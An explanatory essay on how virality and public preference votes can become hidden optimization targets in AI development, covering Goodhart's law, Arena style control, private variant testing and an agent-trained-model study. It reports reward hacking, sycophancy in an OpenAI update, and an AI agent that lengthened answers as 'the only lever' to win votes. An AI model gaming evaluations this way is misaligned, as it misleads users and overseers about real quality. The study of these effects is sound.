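# Social media virality as a hidden optimization target in AI model development

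## What it means for virality to be a hidden target

Virality is the spread of a post because people pass it on to others. When a company releases a new AI model, people post what it made for them, such as a small game, a drawing or a web page made from a one-sentence request. These posts bring the company users, investment and reputation. They may also shape the models if developers keep only the versions whose outputs people share. Virality would then be a hidden optimization target, meaning a quality that selection or training increases even though it isn't a stated objective.

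A model asked to build an online shop might produce one that looks superb in a twenty-second clip. Product photographs glide past, the basket fills, and a confirmation appears after the click on "Buy". But no code saves the order, so the shop's owner would never learn of it. Another model might produce a dull grid of products that stores every order correctly. Only the second shop could stay in business, but the first makes the better clip because the clip shows only the front end, the part of an application that a user sees. The back end, which stores data, checks permissions and applies rules, is not visible.

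### Sharing, preference and use

Virality is different from preference and engagement. A viewer who reposts a clip adds to its virality. Preference is a person's choice of one answer over another when shown both, as when visitors to the public site Arena vote between two anonymous models. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by its number of daily active users. An attractive page probably helps with all three, which makes it tempting to use one as a measure of another.

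Research on ordinary social media posts gives some reason to doubt that shares measure use or approval. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) covers more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. People had not clicked about 75% of the links they forwarded, so something can be shared widely but used very little. Rathje and Van Bavel, in *The Psychology of Virality*, describe a "paradox of virality" in which widely shared content is often not widely liked. In one survey they discuss, 511 Americans said that divisive posts go viral but should not. A small minority may also do most of the sharing. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there.

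Engagement has its own gap. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two sets of tweets for 806 Twitter users: those that the site's engagement-based ranking put first, and the latest from accounts the users followed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. (The ranking predicted retweets along with replies and viewing time, so "engagement" in that study includes some sharing.)

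This evidence concerns news and politics, and it may not apply to clips of AI-built websites. Angry content usually spreads best in the studies that Rathje and Van Bavel review, but they list exceptions, including advertisements and science findings, where positive items did better. A model demo looks more like these exceptions. For both kinds of content, the conclusions a study supports depend on what it counted. If voters prefer glossy pages, those pages may well make better clips, but the votes don't measure sharing. A rise in daily users is even weaker evidence of virality, since people also return to a product for its price or out of habit.

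### How a chat model is made

Public reaction can influence every stage of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, code and papers. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly documented models, trained on 15.1 trillion such pieces, and this stage took most of the computing power. Votes can affect pretraining through the filters that decide which web pages count as good, because these filters learn from examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of building training data, took half of its examples from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It kept the answer with the highest score from users' up and down votes, if that score was at least 5, and broke ties in favor of the longer answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, used the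 same method with the same forum, then repeated the web text that its filter rated highest. The effect on the finished model may be slight, because an up-vote is closer to preference than to sharing and the forum supplied only part of the examples.

According to the textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the base model that pretraining produces is generally not yet suited to practical applications. Post-training shapes how it answers and behaves. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers, a signal scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signal may come from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human choices to score answers. If people chose answers for their appearance, the reward model can learn to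 score appearance highly, and it will then do so for many answers that no person reads.

Much current training does not depend on people's taste. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work whose results a program can check. The reinforcement learning for *K2-Horizon*'s largest model used verifiers that score outcomes in areas such as search and tool use. A verifier that placed an order in the glossy shop and then looked for it in the database would give the page no credit. How much public taste can influence training therefore depends partly on how much of the work a company can check and whether it does.

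Developers then choose which model to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluated candidate models for its chatbot ChatGPT that spring. Staff ran test sets and safety checks, and experienced employees tried each candidate by hand. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. Those measures cover approval, preference and engagement, but not sharing.

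Sharing matters most after launch, when posts, press coverage and a rush of new users can affect what a company works on next. These reactions can also help a company correct a mistake. For example, OpenAI withdrew within days the update described in its post, after watching early use and user feedback.

### How a target can stay hidden

Virality can act as a hidden target through choices about which documents to keep, which candidate to ship, and which weakness to fix first, even if no training objective mentions it. If the people making those choices lean toward whatever drew admiration last time, the models will drift that way too, whether or not anyone intended it.

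*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for models that train on their own selected outputs. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that users enlarged. Suppose each new model learns only to imitate the pictures that users picked from its predecessor, with no reward and no rejected pictures in training. The average appeal of the pictures still rises each round, by at least an amount proportional to the variation in appeal among them, until only the most appealing kind is left.

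The proof needs only a consistent rule of choice, so it would apply equally if users picked pictures to post. It also describes the extreme case of training without real data. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed real data into every round, appeal still ended above its starting point, but the model stayed within a bounded distance of the original data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) modeled users whose tastes shift with what they see. Training on curated outputs alone amplified whatever had an early advantage, while enough reference data led to a single stable outcome.

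### Goodhart's law and divided effort

A drift toward shareable outputs would be harmless, or even welcome, if the shareable outputs were also the good ones. But public enthusiasm is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quality that matters, and Goodhart's law holds that proxies tend to become unreliable when people optimize for them. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Its familiar form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

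*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, lists four ways this can happen. In the regressional kind, which is the mildest, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal kind, hard optimization pushes outputs out of the range where the correlation held. In the adversarial kind, something actively manipulates the measure. In the causal kind, which probably fits the glossy shop best, improving the proxy does not improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers run long, but a model that learns to write at length does not become more informative by doing so. Similarly, polish may once have been a fair sign of sound code because careful programmers tended to supply both, but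 a model can learn to produce the polish separately.

Goodhart's law does not explain why the neglected quality would get worse rather than merely fail to improve, but an economic model does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the main version of the model, how burdensome the work is for the employee depends only on total effort, so better pay for one task always draws some attention away from the others. The best contract can then be a fixed wage, with no bonus even for the tasks that are easy to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel to AI, where focusing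 only on the measurable task may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one.

Wang and Huang (2026) formalize this parallel in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that when quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers and the model has a fixed budget of effort, the total result falls short of the best possible. If effort also pays off in the same way in every dimension, each dimension outside the evaluation gets less effort than it should. To illustrate the size of the effect with their formulas, suppose that looks and reliability matter equally, and that each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose also that half of the model's behavior follows a score that credits looks at their true value and ignores reliability. The model then spends four fifths of its effort on looks and one fifth on reliability, although the ideal split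 is even.

That shortfall is relative to the best use of the same budget, so a later model with a larger budget could save more orders than its predecessor and still save fewer than its own budget allowed.

### Ten candidates and one visible score

A small calculation combines the effects of selection and effort. A company has ten candidate versions of a model. Each has a visible quality V, how good its outputs look in a clip, and a hidden quality H, how reliably the shops it builds save orders. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The company picks the candidate with the highest V without measuring H.

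The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If V and H are jointly normal, a candidate with a given V has an expected H of r × V. The winner's expected hidden quality is therefore 1.54 × r, which has the same sign as r.

What decides r? Suppose that, before rescaling,

V = S + T and H = S − T,

where S is a candidate's overall skill and T is the tilt of its effort toward what shows, and the two vary independently. Skill raises both qualities, while tilt moves effort from one to the other. The correlation works out as

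r = (var S − var T) / (var S + var T).

| How the ten candidates differ | r | Average gain in V | Average change in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill varies three times as much as tilt | 0.5 | +1.54 | +0.77 |
| Skill and tilt vary equally | 0 | +1.54 | 0 |
| Tilt varies twice as much as skill | −0.33 | +1.54 | −0.51 |

A fixed effort budget holds S constant. Ten versions of one base model, built with the same computing power and staff, may have little variance in overall skill and much more in tilt, which would make r negative. If they had exactly equal skill, r would be −1, and every gain in looks would come with an equal loss in reliability. Models from different companies or different years vary far more in skill. Public enthusiasm could therefore be a decent guide to which company has the better model, but a bad guide to which of its ten versions that company should release.

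The method can perform poorly even when r is positive. At r = 0.5, the company gains half of what it would have gained by selecting on H directly, and roughly one time in five the winner's hidden quality is below average. Assuming a normal distribution also favors the method. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher can damage the goal.

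### What a proof would need

To show that virality is a hidden target with a cost, evidence would have to establish three links:

1. Public reaction changes a development decision, such as which candidate to release or what to put in the training data.
2. That decision changes the model's behavior.
3. A quality that the public does not see suffers, compared with what the same resources would otherwise have produced.

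Each link can fail while the others hold. A company may celebrate a viral clip but change nothing. Or it may release the most admired version and find that its back ends also improved, as in the top row of the table. The comparison in the last link is the hardest to make, because outsiders rarely see the candidates a company rejected.

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o comes close to supplying all three, though it concerns approval rather than sharing and doesn't mention reposts. The company added a training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and released the update after a trial in which users seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was off. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured this. In its early assessment,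 OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes combined, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause.

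## How public votes score models and what style adds

Arena, the public voting site, began as the research project Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. Its votes measure which answers people prefer, not which ones they share. LMArena has written that each vote "has shaped real-world AI performance and development". If that is right, vote-winning features such as length and bold text have some influence on how models develop, even though they may have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

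### From a prompt to a rating

In a battle, a visitor types a request, such as "Explain how a mortgage works," and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or a tie, and the site names the models only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described this method in *Chatbot Arena* when the site had collected just over 240,000 votes.

Arena excludes some votes using filters listed in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another drops conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025, a third has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model appears on the leaderboard only after its rating has stabilized,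 which takes at least 1,000 votes.

The votes become ratings through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their wins and losses. Each AI model gets one number, and the chance that A beats B depends only on d, the rating of A minus the rating of B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. The rating scale follows a convention borrowed from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

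| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula doesn't account for why people vote as they do. A model that wins 64% of its battles because its code runs gets the same rating as one that wins 64% because its answers look thorough. Chance can also move a rating by roughly 20 points in either direction after 1,000 votes against equally rated opponents. Collecting more votes reduces this error, but it doesn't remove the effect of a taste that most voters share.

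### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, tried to measure that taste. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from two puzzles. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. The proposed solution, style control, adds terms to the formula for how the two answers differ in appearance:

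ln(odds that A wins) = (ln 10 / 400) × d + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a weight estimated from the votes at the same time as the ratings. The four features are the answer's length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages it contains. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values to measure its relative size. Twenty extra tokens (pieces of words) make a difference of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale, in standard deviations. The new rating estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

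Length had by far the largest weight in LMSYS's formula, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Multiplying a weight by about 174 converts it to rating points, so one standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 points, and one of any formatting feature only three to five. The weights depend on which other features the formula includes. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain lists and the weight on lists then included some of the effect of length.

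The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and LMArena added terms for tone and the number of emojis to the formula. Answers in every tone except negative beat neutral ones more than half the time. Very positive answers won 64% of the time. Very negative ones won 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". The ranking changed again, with Claude 3.7 rising and Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick falling. Meta had customized that version of Maverick for human preference, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

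Those win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because they don't control for other differences between the answers. In the full formula, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.029, while length still had a weight of 0.238. Emojis, which critics of the site often mention, had almost no weight (−0.004) once the formula included length, formatting and tone.

LMArena announced that it would add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who copied the style control method for their own arena, report in *RSI Arena* that it became LMArena's default view in May 2025. In August 2025 LMArena returned its web search leaderboard to the formula without style control, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two terms for battles that start inside an ordinary chat. Voters in those battles favored the model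 on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models without new votes, using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). Such models may exaggerate the voters' taste for style. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Arena votes to build a test of cases where style conflicts with the voter's choice. Five publicly available reward models picked the preferred answer between 20% and 51% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Arena's own reward models were not among the five and may do better.

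### Bold text in a French arena

The largest recent study of style in public votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It analyzed 137,113 votes, excluding ties, on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. The researchers reconstructed the text on the screen at the time of each vote and added five formatting features to the Bradley-Terry formula.

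Bold text had the strongest link with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, with a 95% interval from 16% to 22%. If the two models are otherwise equal, this gives a 54% win rate, the same as a lead of 30 rating points. Headers added 9% to the odds, lists 7% and emojis 3.5%. Code blocks made no detectable difference overall.

As at Arena, the estimate for any one feature depends on the others in the formula:

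| Included besides the models' identities | Effect of bold on win odds | In rating points | Win rate between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text only | +27% | 42 | 56% |
| All five formatting features | +19% | 30 | 54% |
| Formatting, length and language | +11% | 18 | 53% |

The last row comes from a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes. In that analysis, a more varied vocabulary was more strongly linked to winning (17% higher odds) than bold text was. A voter has to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so voters seem to have responded to more than what stands out at a glance. The vocabulary measure may partly reflect technical terms and other topic-specific words.

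Controlling for formatting leaves the overall order of models mostly intact but moves some of them many places. Ratings with and without the control correlate at 0.985, yet the ratings of 87 of the 116 models (75%) changed by a statistically significant amount. The correlation stays high because the models' ratings cover a wide range, so a shift of 30 points hardly changes the overall order of strong and weak models. Where ratings are close together, the same shift can move a model past many rivals. With the control, Mistral Large 2512, which formats heavily, fell from 3rd place to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

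Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies style control by default, showed even larger moves in July 2026. Turning style control off moved GPT-5.3 from 1st place to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 from 28th to 2nd. A developer who wanted to learn from the top-ranked model would have copied a quite different one depending on that setting.

### Bias or clarity

Style control separates votes that go with measured formatting from votes that don't, but it cannot determine why votes and formatting go together. If voters are impressed by bold text that adds nothing, the adjustment removes a bias. If better models organize their answers better, it removes part of what made them better. LMSYS raised the same problem with length, since a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write an answer that is both longer and more likely to be right.

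The argument that formatting makes answers clearer has serious support. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those studies looked at teaching materials, but someone who asks a chatbot how a mortgage works is also trying to learn.

Tests that involve no votes can help decide between the explanations. If formatting were mostly a bias, the adjusted ratings should agree with those tests better than the raw ratings do, but they did not. Across 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, was 0.717 for the raw ratings and 0.703 for the ratings adjusted for formatting. The adjusted ratings agreed slightly less with all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues checked. Every difference was small enough to be chance,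 so the comparison does not show that style control makes a ranking less accurate, but it does count against treating the adjusted rating as a model's true ability.

When visitors voted after a single exchange, as they did in 89% of battles, extra bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% after a longer conversation. Voters may rely on visible cues when they have little else to judge by, and stop needing them once they have seen how a model handles corrections. However, the comparison was not controlled. Visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different requests or habits. People looking at a screenshot on social media also see only a fragment of a conversation, so appearance could matter at least as much there, although the study did not look at sharing.

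A randomized experiment could largely settle how much style affects votes by showing different voters the same answer with and without its formatting. LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both call for such experiments, but these would cover only the features researchers chose to vary. Arena's four style features likewise leave out flattery and confident wording, so any votes these win still count toward the adjusted rating.

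### Ten models built by AI agents

A smaller study from October 2026 examined both how models were trained and how people voted on them. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) the same base model and six days to turn it into a chat assistant. The agents chose the training data and wrote the training code. Visitors to a research conference and a website then compared the ten assistants, and NVIDIA's own assistant made from the same base model, in blind battles. 795 votes remained after the researchers screened the voters and excluded battles that used web search.

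Voters clearly favored long answers. The longer one won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share was 57% when the two answers were of similar length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The style weights, however, looked quite different from Arena's:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | 95% interval | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | −0.036 to 0.370 | 0.394 |
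| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.118 to 0.485 | 0.222 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | 0.030 to 0.445 | −0.007 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | −0.190 to 0.174 | 0.117 |

In the first round, an extra standard deviation of lists added an estimated 51 rating points, and bold text added about 39. But the intervals are wide, and the effect of bold text disappeared in a second round with 1,096 votes. A sample of this size can show that style as a whole matters, but it can't reliably show which features are responsible.

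Style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten agents' models from 365 rating points to 208, so about 43% of the gap was associated with length and formatting. It also erased the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's assistant held over the best agent-made model, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had trained. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 91 points from the adjustment but still came last.

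The first-round votes also tracked ability. Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant each model had closed on 12 capability benchmarks. This progress correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Agreement was weaker on competition mathematics, where the top scorer on one contest ranked eighth of ten in the votes. That model often reasoned for so long that it ran out of room for a proper answer.

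The correlation of 0.73 is only slightly above the level of about 0.65 at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation with ten models. In the second round, the correlation was 0.30 with style control and 0.19 without it. Each agent also trained its model only once, so another run might have ranked the models differently.

In the second round, each agent received its own model's battles, including the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer length rose from 61 tokens to 508. Its gap to NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control, while its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Some of the gain in votes may reflect real improvement, since many of its first-round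 answers had been very short.

Across all ten models, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters while its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, but three other models became safer on the same test. Models could also do well with voters without writing longer answers. One gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the Astra-trained model kept its place with shorter ones.

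This is unusually direct evidence that votes can change development decisions and, through them, a model's behavior. It does not show that the votes caused the losses in safety, because the agents also had extra training time and their instructions never mentioned safety.

### The dispute over the voters

The harshest criticism of Arena's voters comes from Surge AI, which examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly explained the difference in volume. Surge argues that visitors skim for two seconds and pick whichever answer looks more impressive. Surge sells data labeled by experts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that untrained volunteers judge answers poorly.

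The 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because Surge did not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew the outcome, or how it counted ties. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random votes would disagree with the reviewers half the time, so a rate of 52% would mean that typical votes carry no information about quality. That would be hard to reconcile with how well votes at Compar:IA and in the first round of RSI Arena agreed with benchmarks. Perhaps the sample was unusual, or many of the answers were too close in quality to rank reliably. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward a factual error, but not how often.

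Surge's list of tricks that win votes is partly right. The evidence is strong for length and fair for formatting, but emojis seem to matter little. Surge also says the site has no quality control, which does not fit the filters in Arena's changelog. Hasty voting is still a problem. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and this and their other checks removed about 23% of the votes. Random clicks do limited harm because they pull every win rate toward 50%, which narrows the gaps between ratings but doesn't favor any model. Hasty readers who all prefer the longer answer do more harm because their errors consistently favor models that write longer answers.

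Even careful voters may struggle to tell which answer is better. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the software engineer Goedecke describes asking about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and getting two long, detailed answers that agreed on the main points but emphasized different ones. Goedecke could not tell which was better. On this view, style matters more as models improve because voters can no longer see the differences in content. Goedecke also distinguishes judging an answer from working with a model. Someone debugging code will soon drop a model that only looks helpful, and developers widely admired Claude Sonnet in 2024 even though it did poorly on the leaderboard.

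One argument for Arena is that visitors ask what they want to know, so companies have no fixed list of questions to train on, and the mix changes as people's uses change. Outsiders can also check the results, since Arena has published its ranking code and the 140,000 conversations described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Critics of Arena's style bias rely largely on measurements that the site made possible. Preference also has some value of its own, since a pleasant, clear answer is better for people than an equally accurate one that they don't want to read.

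Arena has also moved beyond single votes by the general public. In November 2025 it introduced a leaderboard that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, and in June 2026 it added one for agents that do extended work. The agent leaderboard draws on what users do during a task, such as downloading a file, retrying a step or expressing disapproval. That partly answers Goedecke's objection, because a person who downloads a file has usually decided it is worth keeping.

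## How companies choose and tune models for the leaderboard

Before releasing a model, a company can enter several versions in Arena under codenames, privately compare how visitors vote on them, and publish one. OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way under the name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 evaluations of public models.

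Under its 2026 policy, Arena gives each unreleased model an anonymous label and enters it in ordinary battles until its rating stabilizes or the company withdraws it. Arena then shares the results and conversations with the company and removes the model from the site. A score appears on the leaderboard only if the company later releases that model. Arena's *FAQ* says that developers already test many variations privately, and that public testing lets visitors "directly influence which models move forward". If that is accurate, votes change development decisions. But votes record preference, as does nearly all of the evidence on private testing, and none of this evidence measures how often people shared an answer.

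### Luck and appeal among 27 variants

If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model and each receives 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, some copies will win more than half their battles by chance. The standard error of each win rate, the typical size of this chance error, is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which is worth about 11 rating points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring copy will look about 22 points better than it is.

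| Identical copies tested | Best copy, in standard errors above the truth | In rating points, 1,000 votes each | In rating points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it can still move a model up several places on the leaderboard. If Arena rated the released model on new votes alone, the expected bias would be zero, because the chosen copy's luck in the original votes would not affect the new ones. If Arena instead added 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000, about 7 of the 22 points would remain.

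Real variants are not identical. One may write longer answers and another may be friendlier, and voters may consistently like one of them more. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings, σ the standard error from voting, and c the number of standard errors in the table above. If both kinds of variation are normal, the winner's apparent lead over the average variant has two parts:

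lasting advantage = c × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck = c × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

For 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, this gives:

| True spread between variants (τ) | Apparent lead of the winner | Part that new votes confirm | Part that new votes remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 15 points | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| 30 points | 64 | 56 | 8 |

When the variants differ more, the company gains more from testing them, and less of that gain comes from luck. The rest of the gain lasts because Arena's voters prefer the chosen variant, though they may prefer it for longer answers as easily as for better ones.

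### The audit and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) is the main study of private testing. It combines data from several sources, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

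To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are estimates, since a model can be wrong about its maker. Meta was also preparing to release its Llama 4 models during this period, so its count may not reflect its usual practice.

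Signs of the same practice appeared earlier, in November 2024. A Google model reached first place on November 14, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a second Google model retook the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that one company is unlikely to top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. That seems plausible, although Google could also have finished two updates close together.

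Arena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more models. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an "unstated policy", saying its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The LMSYS (2024) policy page does have a section on such models, but Arena also promised that a future version would explicitly allow every provider to test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear, and that a small lab could have read them without realizing it could enter ten models at once.

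The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains from testing multiple variants. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although their paper's summary box gives about 100 points from 10. Arena's analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the paper's simulation only draws numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model behind Arena's ratings. The published paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits that model to them, which seems to answer part of the objection.

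Most of the remaining disagreement comes from what each side assumed about the variants. The technical note simulated identical submissions. The calculation above gives a gain of 14 points for 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's 11. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points in their measured ratings, more than voting error alone would produce after 1,000 votes. Arena is probably right that luck adds little, at least once a model has several thousand votes, but that doesn't settle how much a company can gain by testing variants that differ.

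Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. A company that could keep one score private would have published the 1069 and gained four places for the same model. Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference in performance. That is correct, since the intervals extend about 20 points on either side, but the gain in rank does not depend on such a difference.

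The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release, each slightly better on different benchmarks. On Arena they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The difference may be real even though these intervals overlap too. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly 3% of the time if these were the only two versions compared. A true gap of 38 points would mean a 55% win rate for the higher-scoring version. When a company's own tests don't clearly favor either candidate, as here, Arena votes could easily decide which one it chooses.

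Arena considers that a benefit. It argues that any sizable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. In a response quoted by The Decoder, its operators add that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This defense is reasonable for qualities that voters can judge, such as clear explanation, but weaker for mistakes that most voters would miss in a long answer.

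### Learning from Arena's questions

Private tests also give a company examples of what visitors ask. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to the model. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

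Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its leaderboard statistics and that the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena was responding to the 8.9% share, which covers only the fully open-source models. The paper's two shares for open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

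Part of the imbalance comes from some models appearing more often than others. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Arena shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Its rating calculation corrects for uneven appearances, but companies whose models appear more often still collect more prompts.

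The prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them, so one month's prompts are a fair guide to the next month's. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Cohere had received and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

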